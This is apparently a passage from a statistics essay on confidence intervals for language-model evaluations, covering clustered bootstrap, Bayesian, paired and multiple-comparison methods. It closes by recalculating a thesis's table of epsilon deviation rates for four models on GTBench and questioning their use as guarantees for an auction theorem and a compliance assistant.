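*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a paper on using language models to select studies for systematic reviews, goes further and advises against both binomial intervals and bootstrapping in that setting, because the abstracts in a review are unlikely to be independent draws from one distribution. Resampling whole problems allows for answers that share a problem, but it still assumes that the problems themselves are independent draws from one distribution. If a researcher wrote 50 gambles by hand, "new problems of the same kind" has no exact meaning. Zhou and colleagues had a similar difficulty because they used the most recent problems on a website, and they call the larger population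 an idealisation.

### The clustered bootstrap

To get an interval for new problems, the researcher can resample whole problems:

1. Calculate the share of wrong answers on each of the J problems.
2. Draw J problems at random with replacement, keeping all the answers to each one together.
3. Average the shares of wrong answers over the problems drawn, counting a problem twice if it came up twice.
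4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as the 95% interval.

Resampling the answers within each problem, as well as the problems themselves, counts the same noise twice, because the observed shares of wrong answers already vary from being based on only K answers each. The job-search company Indeed compared the methods on its engineering blog by simulating a model with 70% accuracy on 200 inputs, with five answers to each. Resampling whole inputs gave 95.2% coverage. Resampling the answers too gave 98.9% coverage, with intervals 31% wider.

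The within-problem correlation in that simulation was only about 0.025, so almost all the variance came from sampling answers. Zhou and colleagues used the two-step method on data with a much higher correlation. In their simulations, the double counting widened the intervals by less than 5%, and coverage was close to 95%.

Indeed also tested bootstrapping the most common of the five answers to each problem. The coverage was zero because this method estimates the error rate of a majority vote, which is lower than that of a single answer. For example, if a model is right 70% of the time on every two-option problem, the majority of three answers is right 78% of the time.

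Researchers disagree about how well the bootstrap works in small samples. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against it below 100 items, after simulations in which most versions gave intervals that were too narrow. Indeed recommends it, but its simulations used at least 100 inputs and an accuracy well away from 0% and 100%. Both results are consistent with using the bootstrap for a few hundred problems and a moderate error rate. For fewer problems, a researcher can take the average of the J error shares and use

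average ± t · (standard deviation of the shares)/√J

where *t* comes from Student's t-distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. This also has zero width if the model makes no errors.

### Larger clusters, and too few of them

Problems can also resemble each other. If 200 gambles come from five templates, a model that misreads one template will get many of the gambles wrong. Miller found that allowing for shared passages roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Those questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%.

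The adjustment is simple to calculate. The researcher subtracts the overall average from every score and adds up the results within each cluster. Then

clustered standard error = √(sum of the squared cluster totals) / n

When clusters are nested, researchers should usually resample the largest independent unit. *JudgeSense* (2026) first treated its test items as independent, although its 250 relevance items came from only 50 topics. Clustering by source instead changed none of its conclusions, though it could have.

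Even a slight correlation matters in a very large cluster. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 859 per subject. With a correlation of 0.01 within subjects, the whole test would provide about as much information as 1,260 independent questions. Clustering by subject is appropriate only if the 14 subjects represent a wider range of subjects. Someone interested only in these 14 should keep them fixed and resample questions within each.

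The clustered bootstrap becomes unreliable when there are few clusters. With J clusters, it underestimates the variance by a factor of (J − 1)/J, and it doesn't widen the interval to allow for the uncertainty in that variance, as the t-distribution does. For roughly normal data, its intervals are about 3% narrower than the t interval with 50 clusters, 9% with 20, 18% with 10 and 37% with 5. There is no sharp threshold for how many clusters are enough, and skewed data need more. If only one of ten templates causes errors, neither method can reliably estimate how often a new template would.

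*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that test sets for language models often draw on only two to ten sources. If each category of problem comes from a single source, no calculation on those data can separate the effect of the source from that of the category. The paper therefore takes an estimate of the variance between sources from other evaluations, which works only if the new sources vary about as much as the old ones.

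### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical model estimates the overall error rate and the variation between clusters together. In Bowyer and colleagues' version, the overall rate θ has a uniform prior from 0 to 1. Each cluster's rate is drawn from a beta distribution with mean θ, and a parameter *d* controls how closely the cluster rates group around θ.

To fit the statistical model, they draw 10,000 pairs of θ and *d* from the prior and weight each pair by the probability it gives to the observed numbers of correct answers across all clusters. They then resample the values of θ according to these weights and take the middle 95% of the resampled values as the interval. This interval has a positive width even if the language model makes no errors. In their simulations with small clustered data sets, only this method had the right coverage, and Miller's clustered standard errors gave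 intervals that were too narrow.

The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because the simulated data came from the model the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions of θ, with similar results, but they don't describe testing other distributions of *d*. The correlation within a cluster is 1/(1 + d), and their prior gives a correlation below 0.25 only a 5% probability. With few clusters and answers that vary a lot, as in Indeed's simulation, this prior could make the intervals too wide.

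Other hierarchical models, such as HiBayES (Luettgau et al., 2025), share information between subject areas. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this sharing can add bias when data are scarce, because it pulls the estimates for unusual areas towards those for the others. It proposes reporting a range of results from different priors. The range is wide in small samples, which shows how much the answer depends on the prior.

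### Comparing two models

If two models answer the same problems, the researcher should compare them problem by problem. Suppose models A and B each answer 200 problems once:

| | B right | B wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A right | 168 | 2 |
| A wrong | 14 | 16 |

Model A has an error rate of 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.20 from the normal approximation. Model B has an error rate of 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13). The intervals overlap, so a reader might conclude that the data don't show which model has the lower error rate.

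But the models differ on only 16 problems, and B does better on 14 of them. If neither model were better, a split at least that uneven would occur only 0.4% of the time. The difference in error rates is 0.06, and its standard error depends only on the problems where the models differ:

standard error = √(((14 + 2)/200 − 0.06²)/200) ≈ 0.020

The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.10, which excludes zero. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would give an interval from −0.003 to 0.123. Pairing the answers by problem narrows the interval because many of the same problems are hard for both models, and that shared difficulty cancels out of the difference.

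Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a poor test of whether two error rates differ, even when the estimates aren't paired. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), for example, lets models share a rank if their Bayesian intervals overlap. For two independent estimates with the same standard error, the difference is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 1.41 times the margin of either 95% interval, but the intervals overlap until it reaches 2 times the margin. Requiring no overlap therefore amounts to testing at a level of about 0.6%. Intervals that don't overlap do indicate a difference, but the estimates can also differ significantly when the intervals overlap.

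The normal formula for a paired difference has the same weakness in small samples as the formula for a single rate. Arawjo recommends an adjustment by Bonett and Price, which adds one to each of the two counts of problems on which the models differ. In the example, the counts become 15 and 3 out of 202, and the interval still runs from 0.02 to 0.10. In Arawjo's simulations, this method had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method for paired data, which got worse beyond about 125 items.

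When two models answer each problem several times, the researcher calculates the difference in their error shares for each problem and resamples whole problems, using the same draw for both models. Repeated answers can help more in this comparison than in estimating a single error rate. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that in paired comparisons the noise from sampling answers is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, because pairing removes much of the noise from the questions. Zhou and colleagues' finding that repetition adds little precision is compatible with this, since it concerned the score of one model at a time.

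Miller also gives a formula for how many problems a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level,

number of problems = 7.85 · (variance of the per-problem difference) / δ²

In the example, that variance is 0.076. Detecting a difference of 0.03 between similar models would take about 670 problems with one answer each.

### Comparing many models

With 16 models there are 120 pairs. If all the models were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce six false differences on average. Part of the top-ranked model's lead is also due to luck, for the same reason that the highest of several noisy payoffs is too high.

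The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. The Šidák correction is slightly less strict, and Arawjo recommends it for intervals. For 120 pairs, the Šidák correction raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 3.52, which makes each interval 80% wider. A researcher who decides in advance to compare 15 models with one baseline needs a multiplier of only about 2.93.

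These corrections are stricter than necessary when the comparisons are correlated, as they are when all the models answer the same problems. The Romano–Wolf procedure accounts for that correlation by resampling the problems many times and recording, each time, the largest difference in standard errors that chance produces across all pairs of models. A pair counts as different if its observed difference exceeds 95% of these maxima. The procedure then sets that pair aside and repeats the test on the rest with a lower threshold. Arawjo found that it performed well for significance tests with at least 30 items.

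Even without a strict correction, Zhou and colleagues could separate only three of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models they ranked, using the paired bootstrap and judging each pair at the 95% level. Neighbours are the hardest models to tell apart, and many models further apart in the ranking did differ clearly. But for all except one model, the 95% interval for its rank covered two to four places.

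## A published table of epsilon values, recalculated

Dongxin Guo's doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, *The Deterministic Horizon* (May 2026), contains a table of ε values for four language models. Guo uses them in a theorem about auctions and in a running example about an assistant that answers questions about financial regulation. The table is small enough to recalculate with the formulas for an error rate.

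### The definition and the table

In the thesis, an agent is (k*, ε)-rational if it correctly evaluates everything up to k* steps ahead and deviates from the best response it could find within those steps with probability at most ε. It may make mistakes on anything that takes more than k* steps. The table uses k* = 2, so missing an immediate win counts as an error, but missing a trap five moves away does not. This restriction matters because Guo also reports that GPT-4 solves only 53.4% of games with complete information.

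Guo estimated the values from 500 instances of games in GTBench, a public test suite, and computed the intervals with 10,000 bootstrap resamples.

| Model | Deviation rate (ε₁) | Prompt reversal (ε₂) | Total (ε) | Printed 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.138 | 0.019 | 0.157 | 0.131 to 0.184 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.112 | 0.015 | 0.127 | 0.103 to 0.152 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.176 | 0.031 | 0.207 | 0.178 to 0.238 |
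| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.193 | 0.027 | 0.220 | 0.191 to 0.251 |

The first column is an error rate for decisions within two steps, the second is the probability that changing the prompt reverses the model's preference between two options, and the third is their sum. Only the first column matches the definition of ε, so GPT-4's ε by that definition is 0.138. The theorem requires the larger figure, 0.157.

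GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other three models from 2024. Guo calls the measurements illustrative and expects the values to change with new model versions.

### The games behind the numbers

*GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on ten games, against each other and against ordinary game-playing programs. Four of the games have no chance or hidden information: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Nim and Breakthrough (a race to the far side of a small board). The other six are a three-card version of poker, liar's dice, the dice game Pig, a sealed-bid auction, a negotiation over a pool of items, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

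Their main score compares the points that two players earn:

score = (own points − opponent's points) / (own points + opponent's points)

A model with 30 wins and 20 losses scores 0.2. This score can't be converted into a deviation rate, because one bad move can lose a game the model otherwise played perfectly. In the four games without chance, every model scored about −1 against a program that searches ahead, which could mean one mistake per game or a mistake on every move. Guo therefore needed a new scoring rule for the whole table. Guo also needed new games for at least half of it, because Duan and colleagues didn't test Claude 3 Opus or Mixtral 8x22B.

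That rule has to define the best response. A program can work this out for tic-tac-toe, but in the auction the winner pays their own bid, so the best bid depends on what the rival is likely to do. The best response is even harder to define in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating can be the better strategy against an opponent who copies the player's last move. Duan and colleagues count every cooperative round as a loss in their measure of regret, and GPT-4's regret was higher than the smaller CodeLlama's because it cooperated more often. Guo's account of the measurement doesn't list the best responses for the ten games, so a reader can't tell whether cooperation counts towards the 0.138.

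Illegal moves raise a similar problem. Duan and colleagues ran matches until they had 50 in which every move was legal, and counted only those as valid. For CodeLlama with step-by-step reasoning, only 58% of Breakthrough matches were valid. If Guo followed the same practice, the deviation rate excludes some of the worst decisions.

The account of the measurement gives no sampling temperature either. GTBench's default is 0.2, and its results show that the setting matters. When GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.8 played against itself at 0.2, the copy at 0.8 won only about a third of the points in the games without chance. The two were about equal in the other games.

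### Recalculating the intervals

If the 500 instances are independent and each counts once, the standard error for GPT-4 is √(0.157 × 0.843/500) ≈ 0.0163. The 95% interval is then 0.125 to 0.189, which is wider than the published one. The recalculated intervals for the other three models are also wider than the published ones.

| Model | Printed as 95% | 95%, 500 independent | 90%, 500 independent | Observations needed for the printed width at 95% |
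| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.131 to 0.184 | 0.125 to 0.189 | 0.130 to 0.184 | 724 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.103 to 0.152 | 0.098 to 0.156 | 0.103 to 0.151 | 710 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.178 to 0.238 | 0.171 to 0.243 | 0.177 to 0.237 | 701 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.191 to 0.251 | 0.184 to 0.256 | 0.190 to 0.250 | 732 |

Every printed limit is within 0.001 of the limit of a 90% interval. Random variation in the bootstrap can't explain the gap, because with 10,000 resamples it moves each limit by only about 0.0004. The prompt-reversal term can't explain it either. If Guo treated that term as a known constant and resampled only the deviation rate, GPT-4's margin would be 0.030, larger than the printed 0.0265.

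The simplest explanation is that these are 90% intervals with the wrong label. Or Guo may have counted decisions rather than whole games. About 715 decisions would give all four printed widths, but decisions within one game resemble each other, so they carry less information than 715 independent ones.

It's also possible that Guo resampled separately within each of the ten games. This keeps the mix of games fixed, so differences between games don't widen the interval. To produce the printed widths, those differences would have to make up about 30% of the total variance for all four models. That is plausible for one model, since GTBench's games vary so much in difficulty, but it is less plausible that all four models would have the same share. The thesis doesn't give enough detail to decide between these explanations.

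### Checking whether a fraction is possible

A reader can also check a published fraction without any of the underlying data. Brown and Heathers (2016) introduced a test called GRIM, which checks whether a reported average of whole numbers is possible for the stated sample size, and tried it on 260 psychology articles. Scrutiny's *GRIM*, the documentation for a software version of the test, applies it to proportions and percentages as well.

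With 500 observations, a proportion must be a multiple of 1/500 = 0.002, so its third decimal must be even. Three of the four deviation rates meet this condition: 0.138 is 69/500, 0.112 is 56/500 and 0.176 is 88/500. Mixtral's 0.193 does not, because it falls between 96/500 (0.192) and 97/500 (0.194).

All four prompt-reversal values also end in an odd digit, but this means less because they may come from a formula instead of a count. In that case, any total that includes them would not be a count either.

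If the stated sample size can't produce a reported rate, the description of the data is incomplete, though the reason may be harmless. If two of Mixtral's games were unusable, 96 deviations in 498 games would round to 0.193. A weighted average over the ten games could also give 0.193. All four deviation rates are possible with 715 decisions, but this is weak support for that number because about seven in ten three-decimal values are possible with it.

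Guo defines the measurement as the share of games with a deviation, counting only games that need at most two steps of lookahead. If some of the 500 instances needed more than two steps, the denominator would be below 500, and the correct intervals would be wider than the recalculated ones.

### Ten games or 500 observations

All of these calculations treat the instances as independent, but a model that misunderstands Nim will probably make mistakes in many Nim games. The total of 500 would fit ten games with 50 instances each, although Guo doesn't give the breakdown. With an assumed correlation of 0.1 between instances of the same game, the formula for clustered data gives

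500 / (1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 85 equivalent independent observations

The margin for GPT-4 rises from 0.032 to about 0.08, so the interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.23. This interval is still slightly too narrow because there are only ten clusters.

The wider interval applies to other games of this kind, and the narrower one only to these ten, none of which the assistant in the thesis plays. This is a problem for the idea that Guo resampled within each game. If differences between games made up 30% of the variance, the printed interval would be correct for the ten games, but the margin for a new set of games would be about 0.13.

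### Does Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4?

Guo notes that Claude 3 Opus has the lowest ε and considers this consistent with strong strategic reasoning. GPT-4's ε is 0.030 higher. With 500 independent instances per model and no pairing, the standard error of this difference is 0.022. The difference is therefore about 1.4 standard errors, with a 95% interval from −0.013 to 0.073. Even if the printed intervals are correct, it is only about 1.6 standard errors.

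| Comparison | Difference in ε | Standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 0.030 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B | 0.050 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x22B | 0.063 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B | 0.080 | 3.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus and Mixtral 8x22B | 0.093 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B | 0.013 | 0.5 |

With six comparisons, the Bonferroni correction requires a difference of about 2.64 standard errors. Only Claude's leads over Llama and Mixtral meet that threshold, and clustering by game could weaken both results.

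If Claude and GPT-4 played the same 500 instances, a paired comparison might show a difference between them. If we treat the totals as simple error rates, GPT-4 deviated in about 78 instances and Claude in about 64. The difference would be significant at the 5% level if both models deviated in at least 42 of the same instances, but the table doesn't report this overlap.

### The theorem

Guo asks whether language models will behave honestly in an auction or a similar procedure. The theorem covers obviously strategy-proof procedures, in which, at every decision, the worst result of playing honestly is at least as good as the best result of departing from honesty. The rising-price auctions that Zhu and colleagues tested are an example. They suit an agent with limited lookahead because bidders don't need to think through every possible rival bid.

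For an agent that looks two steps ahead, the theorem limits the probability of a violation:

ε ≤ ε₁ + ε₂, where ε₂ ≤ T · σ²/δ²

T is the number of decision points, σ is the typical shift in the model's valuation when the prompt changes, and δ is the smallest margin by which the honest option is better. The second part uses Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability that a quantity with standard deviation σ differs from its mean by δ or more at σ²/δ². Adding the terms gives a valid upper bound even if the two kinds of failure are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities.

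Guo limits the number of decision points to ten and the ratio σ/δ to 0.05, so the second term is at most 10 × 0.05² = 0.025. But the table gives 0.031 for Llama and 0.027 for Mixtral, so those two values must come from conditions outside these limits. With ten decision points, Llama's value would require a ratio of about 0.056.

The full proof in the appendix assumes deviation rates between 0.05 and 0.15. The total is then at most 0.175, which is below the proof's threshold of 0.2 for practical use. Llama and Mixtral have deviation rates above 0.15 and totals above 0.2, so neither is suitable by that standard. For GPT-4, the stated limits guarantee only that the total is at most 0.138 + 0.025 = 0.163.

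A larger problem is that the two terms may cover different units. The prompt-reversal term covers all T decision points. Guo describes the deviation rate as a share of games in one place and as a share of decision points in the appendix. If the rate is per decision, the theorem must multiply it by T too. With a rate of 0.138 and independent errors, an agent would deviate at least once in 36% of procedures with three decisions and in 77% of those with ten, but the formula would still give 0.157 for GPT-4.

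### An estimate used as a guarantee

After the theorem, Guo writes GPT-4's result as ε ≤ 0.157 and rounds it up to 0.16 for the rest of the chapter, giving the upper end of the interval, 0.184, beside the rounded figure. But 0.157 is an estimate, and an estimate of this kind falls below the true value about half the time. Rounding it up by 0.003 adds less than a fifth of a standard error.

The difference between 0.157 and 0.184 can matter a good deal when a formula multiplies ε. In another of the chapter's theorems, about agents that form groups, the probability that no agent wants to switch groups is at least 1 − nε − η, where n is the number of agents and η is the probability that two steps of lookahead are not enough. Before subtracting η, this bound for three agents is 0.53 with ε = 0.157 and 0.45 with ε = 0.184. With seven or more agents, it is negative for both values of ε, so it guarantees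 nothing. Guo's experiments included groups of 8 and 16, and he measured 73.2% of outcomes as stable across all group sizes, but this result doesn't follow from the theorem.

Guo also combines the auction with cryptographic proofs that each agent did the computation it promised. The proof limits the expected loss of welfare to

V · (nε + m · e^(−κ))

where V is the highest value of a task, m is the number of tasks, and κ measures the strength of the cryptography. With three agents and ε = 0.16, the first term is 0.48V. Guo reports 0.16V, because the final statement of the theorem uses notation that drops constant factors, including the number of agents.

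Only the cryptographic term of the loss is below 10⁻³⁶ of V, the bound the chapter gives elsewhere for the whole loss. For 100 tasks at the usual security level, that term is about 100 × 2⁻¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁷. The ε term is 36 orders of magnitude larger, so the guarantee depends almost entirely on the GTBench estimate.

### From board games to compliance

The assistant in the thesis serves a financial institution, which prefers lenient readings of the rules; its regulators, who prefer strict ones; and its auditors, who want results they can reproduce. Guo writes that the GTBench measurements "transfer directly" to this setting and that the assistant deviates from honest play by at most 0.157 across all three groups.

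The measurements are averages over games, so the rate in any one game could be much higher or lower. GPT-4 could average 0.157 by always deviating in one game and about 6% of the time in the other nine. A compliance question might resemble either kind of game. The assistant's rate could also be far below 0.157, since an obviously strategy-proof procedure is easier than most GTBench games.

Zhu and colleagues found that small changes to the prompt had large effects in a school-matching task where models submit full rankings. Ranking schools honestly is a dominant strategy in this task, but the task does not meet the stricter standard of being "obviously strategy-proof". Telling models that a rejection only moves an application to the next choice cut the average error from 4.2% to 0.2%. Prompts that asked models to plan through the rounds or think about their opponents made play worse overall.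 The researchers say their results don't establish that the same changes would help on unrelated tasks. If error rates vary this much within one task, a rate measured on ten unrelated games is weak evidence of how often a compliance assistant will err.

Guo answers part of this criticism by stating the example's limits. The thesis describes the assistant as "not a deployment claim but a concreteness device", and Guo has tested it on a set of compliance questions but has not put it into regulated use. Guo also warns that an ε of 0.16 means about one in six actions may violate the honesty condition, which might be acceptable in a low-stakes market but not where safety is critical. The theorem doesn't cover prompts chosen by an adversary. These limits make the example much more modest, but 0.157 is still not an upper bound.

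### What a valid upper bound would need

The researcher would first have to define the estimand as the probability of at least one deviation in a complete run of the actual procedure. The test runs would have to use the same model version, temperature and prompts as that procedure. The researcher would then sample runs from each of the three groups, score them against an answer key fixed in advance, and calculate a one-sided upper confidence limit that allows for clustering.

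For 500 independent runs and an estimate of 0.157, the one-sided 95% limit is 0.157 + 1.645 × 0.0163 ≈ 0.184. This happens to equal the upper end of the interval Guo prints, so 0.184 could serve as an upper bound for an average over independent games. If the runs fell into ten clusters with a within-cluster correlation of 0.1, the limit would be about 0.23. If the estimate stayed at 0.157, showing that the rate is below 0.16 would take about 40,000 independent runs, because the margin would have to shrink to 0.003.

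Each group also needs its own limit. An overall rate of 0.157 could come from rates of 0.03 each for the institution and the auditors and 0.41 for the regulators. No random sample of prompts is enough if the institution can choose how to word its questions, because it can look for the wording that makes the assistant deviate most.
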